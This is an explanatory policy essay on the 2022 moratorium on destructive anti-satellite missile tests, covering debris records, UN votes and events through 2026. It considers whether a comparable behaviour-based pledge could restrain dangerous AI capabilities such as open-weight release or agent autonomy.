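# Anti-satellite test restraint as a model for restraining dangerous AI capabilities

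## What did states promise not to do in space, and what would an AI version be?

An anti-satellite weapon disables or destroys satellites. The United States, Russia, China and India have each used a missile launched from Earth to destroy a satellite of their own. Every such test leaves debris in orbit that can strike any country's spacecraft. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct any more of these tests, though the promise did not require it to give up its missiles. By January 2025, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, 37 other countries had made the same promise.

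The promise therefore limits one specified act and lets states keep the means of doing it. The usual alternative in arms control is to limit a capability, by banning states from building or possessing the means at all. Artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to restrain that way, because the systems that could do great harm are largely the same ones people want for medicine, programming and research. A promise modelled on the one in space would require less. How much less, and how much protection it would provide, depends on what the space promise covers, which in turn depends on some facts about orbits.

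### How a missile destroys a satellite

A satellite stays up by moving sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. At a height of 500 km, it must travel at about 7.6 km per second, and it circles the Earth in roughly an hour and a half. Low Earth orbit, the region below about 2,000 km, holds satellites used for communications, photographing the ground and military intelligence. A satellite orbiting above the equator at 35,786 km takes a day to circle the Earth, so it stays above one point on the ground. Almost none of today's missile interceptors are powerful enough to reach that height.

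A direct-ascent missile climbs from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to a point that the satellite is about to pass, without entering orbit itself. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, a booster rocket lifts a small "kill vehicle" to the right height and releases it, and the vehicle's own sensors then steer it into the target. The vehicle needs no explosive because the speed of the collision does more damage than a warhead would. As a rough rule, a missile that can carry a payload 2,000 km across the Earth can lift the same payload about 1,000 km straight up. Satellites are easy targets because they follow predictable paths and can barely dodge, which is one reason interceptors built for missile defence can double as anti-satellite weapons.

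The collision turns one object into thousands, each with a slightly different speed and therefore a different orbit. According to an analysis by Brian Weeden, a specialist in space security, quoted in Popular Science's *This week’s destroyed Russian satellite created even more dangerous space debris*, the debris from China's 2007 test began to spread along the satellite's old path within minutes and had formed a ring around the Earth within ten days.

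How long the debris ring lasts depends mainly on the height of the collision. Traces of air persist hundreds of kilometres up and slow the fragments, which then sink into thicker air, slow further and finally burn up. Each fragment keeps returning to about the height of the collision, even if the impact threw the far side of its orbit much higher. Fragments from a low collision therefore pass through relatively thick air on every orbit, while many from a high collision meet almost none.

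### Four collisions since 2007

The record since 2007 supports this. "Trackable" here means larger than about 10 cm, which is big enough for ground sensors to follow individually.

| Country | Date | Altitude | Trackable fragments | Fragments still in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | January 2007 | 865 km | 3,536 | over 2,500 (January 2025) |
| United States | February 2008 | about 250 km | about 175 | none |
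| India | March 2019 | about 300 km | about 400 | 1 (April 2022) |
| Russia | November 2021 | 480 km | over 1,800 | about 300 (February 2023) |

China hit Fengyun-1C, one of its own ageing weather satellites. The altitude and fragment count come from the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). Eighteen years later, about seven in ten of those fragments were still in orbit. Russia hit a dead Soviet satellite, Cosmos 1408, at a height that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2021) put at 480 km. Air drag at that height cleared the debris much faster. Five-sixths of the catalogued pieces had fallen out of orbit fifteen months after the test, according to the Secure World Foundation. *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (Samson, 2026) reported that some were still in orbit in June 2026.

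The Indian figures are less well sourced than the others. The altitude and the count of 400 come from a summary table on a website, Orbital Radar's *Anti-Satellite Weapons*. Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, mention only hundreds of fragments and say that one trackable fragment remained three years later. Either way, India and China carried out much the same kind of test, but China's left a hazard that will last for decades.

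Most of the debris is too small to track. On the day of the Russian test, U.S. Space Command initially counted more than 1,500 trackable fragments and expected hundreds of thousands of smaller ones (*Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris*, 2021). A one-centimetre piece can wreck a spacecraft. The International Space Station, which had two Russians aboard at the time of the test, had to manoeuvre around debris from it in June 2022. The Russian foreign ministry maintained that the fragments threatened nobody.

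A few events have produced most of the tracked debris. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, traces 73 percent of it to twenty sources, including exploded rocket stages, an accidental collision in 2009 and the Chinese test. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 6,904 catalogued fragments from all anti-satellite tests to date, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. One Chinese and one Russian test produced more than three-quarters of those 6,904 fragments, so a promise that prevented even one more high-altitude collision would be worth having.

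### What the American promise covers

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the commitment on 18 April 2022 at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022), the American government promised to refrain from "destructive, direct-ascent" tests of anti-satellite missiles and wanted this restraint to become an international norm. The text includes no inspections, penalties or end date. The commitment is a moratorium, which a government declares on its own and can revoke the same way. Each word of the commitment narrows its scope, leaving the United States free to do what falls outside it.

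The promise covers only destructive tests, meaning those that break something. Panda and Silverstein note that the United States may still fire the same missile at a simulated target, an empty point in space where a satellite might have been. A state can learn a great deal that way. China launched its interceptor without a known target in 2005, sent it close past a satellite in 2006, and hit a satellite in 2007. Russia fired its Nudol missile at points in space several times before firing one at Cosmos 1408, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. The Federation of American Scientists goes further and argues that a state with good missile defences can use simulations and ordinary interception tests to confirm that it can hit a satellite. If that is right, states that make the promise give up little knowledge, and the promise does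 little to stop them from developing the weapon.

The American commitment covers only direct-ascent weapons, so it leaves out weapons that attack from orbit. A co-orbital weapon is a satellite that manoeuvres close to its target and then strikes. The Soviet version, described in the Secure World Foundation's *Russian Co-Orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), exploded near its target and threw shrapnel to an effective range of 50 metres. Soviet tests of it, at heights between 230 and 1,000 km, made nearly 900 fragments larger than 10 cm, several times as many as the American shot of 2008. Repeating those tests would create the kind of debris the commitment is meant to prevent, but would not breach it. The commitment also leaves out lasers that dazzle or damage a satellite's sensors, jamming of its radio links, and cyberattacks on its controls, most of which make no debris. Of the five kinds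 of weapon the Secure World Foundation lists (co-orbital, direct-ascent, electronic, directed-energy and cyber), the commitment applies to one, and it rules out only one kind of test of that weapon.

The moratorium covers only testing. The Secure World Foundation states that it prevents neither the development of these missiles nor their use in a conflict, though no state has yet used one against another's satellite. The word "testing" is also ambiguous in peacetime. When the United States shot down its own failing reconnaissance satellite in 2008, officials described the shot as a way to keep a tank of toxic fuel from reaching the ground, and did not call it a weapons test. A government could describe a future interception the same way and claim to have kept its promise.

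These gaps make the promise narrow, and the narrowness was deliberate. According to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, talks at the United Nations had stalled for decades over hardware. Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, and the United States replied that nobody could verify it, since verification (checking that another party keeps its promise) would require agreement on which objects count as weapons. The United States and its allies then focused on behaviour instead. Destroying a satellite with a missile is comparatively easy to define, and attribution (establishing who did it) is also easy.

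### The vote and the pledges

The United States then took the idea to the United Nations. On 7 December, seven and a half months after Harris's speech, the General Assembly passed a resolution, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), in which member states called on one another to make the same commitment. They described it as an "urgent, initial measure" and anticipated further moratoriums that might eventually contribute to binding law. The commitment does not cover co-orbital weapons, but the preamble recognises that other anti-satellite systems might do similar harm to the space environment.

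The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions and 20 members not voting. China and Russia voted against, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. India abstained. Of the four states that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, only the United States voted in favour.

Voting for a resolution does not bind a state, and most of the 155 that voted for this one have not made a pledge of their own. The Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests* counted 37 pledging states in October 2023, including the United States. By January 2025 the count had barely grown, to 38, and China, Russia and India had still not pledged.

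### What an AI version would be

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer or computer code. During training, software runs the model on vast quantities of examples and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights according to how well it does. Frontier models are among the most capable of their time, and companies, rather than governments, train most of them.

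A model that can use software tools can work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps to reach a goal. For instance, it might search through files, write a program, run it and correct the errors. Its autonomy level is how much of this it does without a person's decision or approval. Developers run capability evaluations to find out what a model can do, including tests of harmful skills such as breaking into a computer network. They may then keep the model's weights on their own machines and sell access, or publish them as open weights, which anybody can copy, run and modify.

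These systems are dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful uses that are hard to separate. An agent that is good at finding software flaws for engineers to repair is also good at finding flaws to exploit. Missile interceptors pose the same difficulty, and states responded by keeping the interceptors but renouncing one use of them. The proposal for AI is that developers, or their governments, should keep the models but promise not to commit certain named acts that are dangerous and visible to others. The arguments for and against this proposal draw on work about space security and about AI agreements.

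An AI promise would have to specify a harm, a method and an activity, as the American wording does with "destructive," "direct-ascent" and "testing." Each choice leaves related acts permitted, which invites substitution, a shift from the renounced act to a permitted one that serves the same purpose. There are three candidates for the act to renounce.

One AI version would limit dangerous tests. Developers would agree not to run exercises that could cause damage outside the laboratory, such as letting an agent practise attacks on other people's computer systems. This is the closest match in form to the space promise. But unlike satellite destruction, many AI evaluations help developers find dangers before the public is exposed to them, and banning those would leave everyone less safe. The agreement would have to prohibit harmful exercises but allow safety checks, even when both use the same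 model and tools.

Another possible commitment would limit how AI is released and used. A developer might promise not to publish the weights of a model that has shown a specified dangerous skill, or a government might promise not to use AI for a specified purpose, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Published weights resemble debris from an anti-satellite test in that nobody can recall the copies. Unlike debris, though, the copies also do a great deal of good.

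The remaining candidate is a limit on autonomy. Developers would keep and use their most capable models, but a person would have to approve certain steps, or the system would have to stop after a certain point.

The space promise also provides tests for judging all three. The first is whether outsiders could see a breach. After the anti-satellite test of November 2021, the American military identified the missile type and the target and gave a first count of fragments within a day. The second is how much a state must give up. The United States gave up very little because, as Panda and Silverstein observe, it had in practice followed the same policy since 2008. The third is whether rivals would follow. Thirty-eight states have made the pledge, but China, Russia and India have not. An AI promise could do worse on every test, and a ceiling on autonomy has a particular problem with the first.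 Unlike the destruction of a satellite, a system's freedom to act alone comes in degrees, so two honest observers could disagree about whether it had crossed the line.

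## Has the promise changed what states do in space?

No state appears to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since Russia broke up Cosmos 1408 in November 2021. The United States wanted this outcome when it made its promise, but such tests were rare before any state made the promise, so five years without one could easily be luck. Over the same period, the United States, China and Russia have kept developing other ways to attack satellites, including some based in orbit, which the promise does not cover.

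### The record since November 2021

*History of Anti-Satellite Tests in Space* is a public list that Weeden and Kunasek maintain for the Secure World Foundation. They aim to include every test of a known anti-satellite system, and they take their debris counts mainly from the US military's public catalogue of orbiting objects. They last revised the list in February 2025, so information about the period since then has to come from other sources.

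The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held a panel in May 2026. In the transcript, *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation named the countries that have carried out destructive tests and the year each began: the United States in 1959, the Soviet Union in 1963, China in 2007 and India in 2019. No new country had joined them. One of the four could still have tested again, but Orbital Radar's table of major destructive tests, as of August 2026, lists none after Russia's in 2021.

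A destructive test would also be hard to miss. The fragments would enter the American catalogue, and the US government would have strong reason to publicise a Chinese or Russian test, as it did within a day in 2021. A failed attempt is easier to overlook, because an interceptor that misses its satellite leaves no fragments and an outside observer may be unable to tell it from one aimed at an empty point in space. The record therefore covers only collisions, and some failed attempts may be missing from it.

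### How much five quiet years prove

States destroyed four satellites with missiles in the 14.8 years between January 2007 and November 2021. The count is three without the American shot of 2008, which officials did not call a weapons test. At those rates, there would have been an average of 0.9 to 1.2 tests in the 4.6 years from the American promise in April 2022 to the start of December 2026.

The usual model for rare events, the Poisson distribution, assumes that they happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the expected number in some period is *m*, the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−*m*), where *e* is about 2.718. The table applies this formula to several ways of counting the earlier tests.

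| Tests counted | Length of earlier period | Expected, April 2022 to December 2026 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four since 2007 | 14.8 years | 1.25 | 29% |
| Three, without the American shot of 2008 | 14.8 years | 0.93 | 39% |
| Five, starting with an American test in 1985 | 36 years | 0.64 | 53% |
| The American shot of 2008 alone | 14.8 years | 0.31 | 73% |

Based on the record since 2007, a quiet spell this long would have had a 29 to 39 percent chance of occurring even if the promise had done nothing. The last row matters because the United States is the only one of the four that made the promise. Judging by its past record, it would probably have destroyed no satellites in these years anyway, so any larger effect must have come from changes in what China, India and Russia did.

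These percentages are based on very few events, and they depend on which events and years are included. An infographic by the Secure World Foundation (2022) also shows debris from a recent Russian test involving the satellite Cosmos 2535. The table omits it because it was a co-orbital test. The period from 2007 to 2021 begins and ends with a test, which inflates the rate. Starting in 1985, with the earliest test in Orbital Radar's table, makes the recent lack of tests look unremarkable.

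The tests were probably not independent either. The American shot came thirteen months after the Chinese one, and the Secure World Foundation's *Focus Issue*, a briefing for American leaders in early 2025, warned that one such test sets a precedent that encourages others. When events cluster, long gaps between them are more common than the Poisson model predicts, so the real chance of a quiet spell may be higher than the table suggests.

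Longer gaps between tests occurred before any pledge existed. Eleven years passed between the American shot of 2008 and the Indian test of 2019, and about twenty-one between the American test of 1985 and the Chinese one of 2007. If tests occurred at a rate of four in 14.8 years, the present gap would have to last until about 2033 before the chance of a gap that long fell below 5 percent. At a rate of three in 14.8 years, it would have to last until about 2037.

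The absence of anti-satellite tests after 2021 is some evidence that the promise worked. There would certainly have been no tests if the promise was fully effective, and there was a 29 to 39 percent chance of no tests if it had no effect. The absence therefore multiplies the odds that the promise was fully effective, rather than ineffective, by about 2.5 to 3.5. But the same factor applies to any other cause that could have stopped such tests after 2021, including militaries losing interest in them.

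### Jamming, interceptors and close approaches

The Secure World Foundation's 2026 survey covers 13 countries that are developing ways to interfere with or destroy satellites. It found that militaries have used only the non-destructive kinds in current wars. The most common is jamming, which drowns out a satellite's signal with radio noise. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* reports that Russian jamming of satellite navigation around the Baltic has disrupted civil aviation, and that Iran has interfered with ground terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. China probably has significant jamming equipment too, but the survey found no public evidence that it has used any in military operations.

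Work on missiles, which the promise leaves alone, has continued too. The survey examines reports that China may have a new direct-ascent interceptor.

Russia and China have been practising close approaches between satellites. Samson told the CSIS panel that Russia launched three satellites in February 2025 that repeatedly approached one another and later released another object that manoeuvred in the same way. China has been flying satellites in pairs, with one manoeuvring and the other serving as its target. Kari Bingen, who directs CSIS's aerospace project, described a cluster of five Chinese satellites that flew less than a kilometre apart, two of which came within metres of each other.

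A satellite that can do this could attack another one, but it could also inspect, refuel or remove it. Two Chinese satellites seem to have carried out repeated refuelling in a high orbit in the second half of 2025, and China has towed one of its own dead satellites out of the way. The United States has flown joint close approaches with Britain and France. Clayton Swope, Bingen's deputy, thought many of these flights might be technology trials that never lead to a weapon. He worried more about satellites that settle into the same orbital plane as another country's satellite, because they then need little fuel to reach it and an ordinary communications or imaging satellite has no reason to be there.

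Outsiders can see such movements far more easily than their purpose. As Samson explained in the Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026), the positions of satellites are fairly public but their capabilities and intended uses are not. When states list an object in the United Nations register of space objects, they have to give only its general function. France, Germany, Japan and India are planning or building "bodyguard" satellites to protect their most valuable spacecraft, and these bodyguards would also be able to attack from orbit.

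In the most serious recent report, German media said in November 2026 that NATO intelligence services expected Russia to launch a satellite carrying a nuclear weapon before the end of the year. NATO officials have not publicly confirmed this, according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*. Russia denied similar American claims in 2024. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already bans nuclear weapons in orbit, though it does not clearly prohibit conventional ones.

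### The weapons the United States says it has in orbit

On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, told a conference in Maryland that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons" to defend its forces. Eurasia Review's *China Developing Space-Based Weapons That Threaten US National Security, Pentagon Says* describes this as the first time the American military had confirmed placing weapons in space. Meink did not say what the weapons were or how they worked. According to Hindustan Times' *US says it has weapons in orbit*, he told reporters that he had chosen the wording deliberately and that giving details would weaken the deterrent. A Space Force spokesperson said commanders could use the weapons for attack as well as defence.

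The weapons may be less novel than the announcement implied. Down To Earth's expert commentary *The US says it has launched ‘space control weapons’* considers three possibilities. Nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely, since they are illegal in orbit and hard to launch unnoticed. A weapon that physically strikes its target would be legal but surprising. The commentary judges that Washington has most likely relabelled equipment such as jammers to deter Russia and China, which also have such equipment in orbit. The United States has kept its promise in all three cases, but the commentary expects China and Russia to cite the announcement as a reason to expand their own programmes.

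### What China tested in October 2026

In early December, Reuters reported that China had tested a weapon in orbit in late October. A Pentagon official confirmed part of this in a written reply to the broadcaster VOA, carried by Eurasia Review. The official said that the department was "aware of China’s recent space weapon test" and called it evidence that China was developing weapons that threaten American security. The reply did not give a date, a height or a type of weapon, so Business Standard's headline, *Pentagon confirms China tested space-based weapon system in October*, has more detail than the Pentagon's quoted words support.

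The rest came from four people whom Reuters did not name. They said the test took place in low Earth orbit, and CBS News gives its height as about 200 miles (320 km). One said the weapon was part of a system for striking satellites with a missile or other projectile. Two said the test had left no debris field that could endanger other spacecraft. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it knew of no such test, and the foreign ministry declined to discuss it.

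Reuters did not report whether the weapon hit anything. The lack of dangerous debris would fit a test in which the weapon approached or was fired past a target without hitting it. It would also fit a collision low enough for the fragments to burn up fairly soon, since India struck its own satellite at about the same height in 2019. In either case, the test would have complied with the American promise, had China made it.

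If the unnamed sources are right, China tested the weapon without a collision and so created no debris, though using it in war would probably create some. Such a test spares other countries' spacecraft for now, but it can also bring the weapon closer to use.

### Did the promise make testing cleaner?

The promise may have led states to replace collision tests with tests that leave little or no debris. Or states may have had military reasons to prefer those tests anyway, in which case the promise changed little.

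The timing favours the military explanation. Russia probably made at least ten non-destructive Nudol flights before its destructive test of 2021, according to Project Ploughshares' *What kinetic ASAT testing tells us about space security governance*. By the time Harris announced the promise, Russia was already using jamming and cyberattacks in its war against Ukraine, according to Asia Times' *US aims to ban anti-satellite missile tests* (2022). Russia was using these methods before any state made the promise, so they cannot have begun as a response to it. They also have advantages of their own. Jamming leaves the satellite intact, and a jammer's operator is harder to identify than a country that fires a missile into space.

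Comparing states also suggests that the promise itself has not changed what they do. The United States made it and the three other states that have destroyed satellites refused, yet none of the four has carried out another destructive missile test. The United States says that it has weapons in orbit, and China, one of the three that refused, has apparently tested one there.

A dislike of debris probably played some part, but in the American case that dislike had military reasons and predated the promise. In July 2021, four months before the Russian test, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin instructed the armed forces to limit long-lived debris in their space operations. The Space Force's chief, General Chance Saltzman, gave the reasoning in a white paper of January 2024. He argued that a destructive war in space would endanger the satellites American forces need to win. According to the Secure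 World Foundation, the Department of Defense strongly supported the moratorium for similar reasons.

The other states' motives are harder to determine. China may have avoided debris in October because its 2007 test drew heavy criticism, because it now has more satellites to lose, or because it had no need to hit anything. The promise could have strengthened the first reason even though China has not joined it. Showing that it did would require evidence that China, Russia or India cancelled or changed a planned test to avoid blame. The absence of collisions cannot show that, and for now the military explanation accounts for most of what states have done.

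### Where the American commitment stands

The United States seems never to have withdrawn its promise, but the Trump administration does not appear to have reaffirmed it. In early 2025 the Secure World Foundation urged the White House to keep the moratorium and encourage more states to join. The administration has since issued a space policy that does not mention existing international rules for space, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. When reporters asked Trump about the Chinese test in December 2026, he replied that "we test weapons in space" as well. Such tests would not necessarily breach the promise, and nor would Golden Dome, his planned missile-defence network with weapons in orbit.

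The United States seems less interested in joint restraint than it was in 2022, judging by its votes at the United Nations. In late 2025 it requested recorded votes on two space resolutions that the relevant committee had for years adopted without a vote, and then opposed both. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports that the first, on preventing an arms race in space, passed by 177 votes to 2, with only Israel joining the United States. The General Assembly passed the second, on transparency and confidence-building, by 173 to 3. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the loss of consensus a step backward. Neither resolution specifically addressed missile tests, so these votes are only indirect evidence about the promise.

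A separate resolution on responsible behaviour in space, which takes the same approach as the missile promise, passed by 168 to 6 with 2 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records that Iran requested the vote. Most governments therefore still supported limits on behaviour, regardless of Washington's position by then.

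Russia's proposals in autumn 2026 would restrict hardware instead. Two days after Meink's speech, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called for a binding treaty against offensive weapons in space (*Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race*, The Straits Times). Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said Russia would submit a draft complete ban on weapons in space to the General Assembly (*Uzayda savaş tehlikesi*, TRT Haber). Russia and Belarus then told the Assembly's disarmament committee that they opposed any weapons in space, and singled out Golden Dome (*Missile race! Russia and Belarus reject weapons in space*, Fakti.bg). China also says it wants a binding agreement.

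The United States has long rejected the treaty that Russia and China have been promoting since 2008. Its objections include the treaty's weak coverage of ground-based anti-satellite weapons and the long-standing problem of verification, according to Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test, Trump Pentagon Marks Outer Space*. The disagreement reflects each side's concerns about the other. The American promise rules out the kind of test that Russia and China had most recently carried out, while the Russian and Chinese draft would ban the orbital weapons that the United States now says it has.

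A United Nations working group is supposed to bring these approaches together. It held its third session in July 2026 and has until 2028 to recommend ways of preventing an arms race in space. According to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*, the group works by consensus, so the United States, Russia or China could each block a recommendation.

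## Is it better to limit an act or a capability?

The treaty that Russia and China propose would restrict weapons, and the United States once wanted something similar. In 1978 the Carter administration sought a verifiable ban on anti-satellite capabilities with the Soviet Union. The two governments held three rounds of talks but concluded no treaty, largely because the weapons resembled other equipment that both sides wanted to keep. The same problem is more severe for AI.

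### Why the weapon was so hard to ban

A missile-defence interceptor and an anti-satellite missile are nearly the same machine. Both need rocket motors, guidance, navigation and control systems, and a payload. The Federation of American Scientists notes that they also rely on largely the same knowledge and factories. A satellite is usually the easier target. A nuclear missile can arrive at any moment, so defenders must keep interceptors constantly ready, and it may release balloons that imitate warheads or chaff that confuses radar. Comparable defences for satellites are still mostly ideas.

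All four states that have destroyed satellites used a type of missile that can also serve in missile defence. A ban on missiles capable of hitting satellites would therefore have to cover interceptors, which the United States in particular will not give up. The United States and the Soviet Union did limit their interceptors under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, eventually to 100 each at a single site. But the United States withdrew in 2002, and no agreement has restrained missile defence since.

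Weapons that attack from orbit were even harder to limit. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, recounts that Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, fearing that it could attack their satellites. The Americans replied that they would never use the Shuttle that way, but could not think of an acceptable way for the Soviets to check. The Reagan administration later had the same worry about Soviet docking missions. In 1984 it told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought they would reveal too much about American military and civilian spacecraft.

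Politics also played a part. In 1979 the negotiators reached a preliminary text that would have banned testing and using anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the two sides never finished the text. Vaynman and Volpe argue that disputes over verification had stalled the talks well before the invasion. Either way, the negotiators had made some progress on limiting acts but had not solved the problem of identifying the weapons.

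### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe explain the failure with two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly a civilian version could be converted into a military one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

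Low distinguishability means that inspectors must look more closely to catch cheating, and high integration means that looking more closely exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. For example, an inspector who visits a drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones may also learn about its power systems and how many drones the country could make in a war. A technology with both problems is the hardest to control, because only intrusive inspections could verify an agreement and states will not accept them.

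Vaynman and Volpe tested this idea on 24 weapons technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Cases | Examples | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970, satellites before 1970 | Agreements, with few obstacles to checking |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
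| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | Satellites after 1970, cyber weapons, drones | Almost no agreements |

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space launches used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect space launch sites as well as missile sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed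 on limits.

The 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit had no inspection system for satellites, but American officials believed their own intelligence would detect a Soviet violation. During the 1970s, satellites took on many more military and commercial jobs, and spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock became common. States have not agreed on a new treaty limiting weapons in space since then.

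Vaynman and Volpe offer suggestive evidence, but they assigned the ratings themselves, and the most favourable category contains only two cases. Other things also changed between the failed missile talks of 1964 and the successful ones of the 1970s. For instance, the two countries' nuclear forces became more equal, and their spy satellites improved. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder, other things being equal.

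AI rates poorly on both properties. The features that make a system military may lie in its code and weights, which outsiders cannot see, and both armies and businesses want AI for many tasks. Vaynman and Volpe also rate semiconductors and high-performance computers, which AI depends on, low on distinguishability and high on integration. They exclude these technologies from the 29 cases because neither is itself a weapon.

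Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to control military AI to face insurmountable obstacles, and suggest that states manage behaviour instead. They acknowledge a serious drawback to this approach, since other states can respond to a violation only after it has done its damage. Some of the harms people fear from AI might not be survivable, unlike the damage from one more debris cloud.

### What makes states want a limit and keep it

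A limit that outsiders can verify still fails if states value the weapon too much. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, examine attempts at restraint from ancient times onward and conclude that a limit must be both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value relative to its "horribleness," which includes cruelty, indiscriminate harm and the danger of setting off a war. States have largely given up chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons, which do far more harm, because nuclear weapons are much more useful to them.

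Whether restraint is feasible depends on whether the line is clear, whether states can keep to it and check that others do, and how many states must agree. Accidents can end restraint. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities, but in August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and restraint collapsed. Restraint can also fail when the line is badly drawn. Before the First World War, states banned gas only when a projectile released it, so Germany technically kept to the rule when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres.

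Scharre and Lamberth find that fear of retaliation in kind does more to sustain restraint than an agreement's legal status. They cite American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons as a tacit agreement that worked. That description is too favorable, since the Soviet Union tested such weapons about twenty times between 1968 and 1982 and the United States destroyed a satellite in 1985.

A promise not to carry out destructive direct-ascent tests does well by these criteria. Such a test may add little military value, and its debris also threatens the state that carried it out. It is clear whether a satellite has broken up, and a state is unlikely to fire a missile into one by accident. Only four states have ever carried out such a test. The missiles themselves are harder to limit, because they would be valuable in a war and look like missile-defense interceptors.

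General AI capability is even harder to limit. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare banning all military AI to banning the use of industrial technology in war in the nineteenth century. People disagree about what counts as AI, and many countries and companies can build it. Even if inspectors could examine a military system's software, its owner could update the software as soon as they left. Lamberth and Scharre think states might still agree to limit particular military uses.

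One risk of limiting acts is that rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances have generally survived war less well than complete bans. Early in the First World War, Germany tried to follow a rule that submarines must surface and warn merchant ships before sinking them, but this exposed the submarines to attack, and the rule soon broke down. States have kept the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which applies in all circumstances but still allows lasers that dazzle temporarily.

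The American anti-satellite pledge avoids part of this problem because it forbids every destructive direct-ascent test, and testing mostly happens in peacetime. An AI rule would be stronger if it also forbade an act outright. A rule that allowed the act whenever a developer judged it justified would be more like the submarine rule.

### When would an actor refrain?

A simple condition brings these considerations together. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from the works above. A state or company refrains from an act when

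*b* < *h* + *p*(*s* + *r*)

Here *b* is the benefit of the act over the best permitted substitute, *h* is the harm the act does to the actor itself, and *p* is the chance that others detect the act and attribute it correctly. If they do, the actor suffers a penalty *s* and loses *r*, the value of other actors' restraint, because they stop holding back. The condition multiplies only *s* and *r* by *p* because the actor suffers *h* whether or not anyone finds out.

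The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units.

| | Debris-making test | Profitable, hidden AI activity |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit over the best substitute, *b* | 2 | 10 |
| Harm to the actor, *h* | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of detection and attribution, *p* | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Penalty, *s* | 2 | 10 |
| Others' restraint lost, *r* | 4 | 10 |
| Total expected loss, *h* + *p*(*s* + *r*) | 8.7 | 3 |
| Outcome | Refrains | Goes ahead |

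In the first case, the state would refrain even if nobody could detect the test, because the harm to its own satellites exceeds the benefit. That roughly fits the United States, which had stopped destroying satellites well before it promised to stop. But a state with an unproven missile and few satellites might have a *b* of 8 and an *h* of 1. If no other state is holding back, *r* is 0 and the state expects to lose only 2.9, so it tests. China may have been in that position in 2007.

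The AI developer in the second case goes ahead despite facing a larger penalty than the state, because it probably will not be caught. To deter it, the chance of detection would have to rise from 10 percent to more than 45 percent, or the combined penalty and loss of others' restraint would have to rise from 20 to more than 90. A permitted substitute would also deter it if it were good enough to reduce *b* below 3.

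A ban on a capability usually makes *b*, the benefit of breaking the ban, larger than a ban on an act does. Giving up one kind of test means losing only what that test adds, but giving up a capable AI model also means losing all its legitimate uses. A capability ban therefore needs better detection or heavier penalties to hold.

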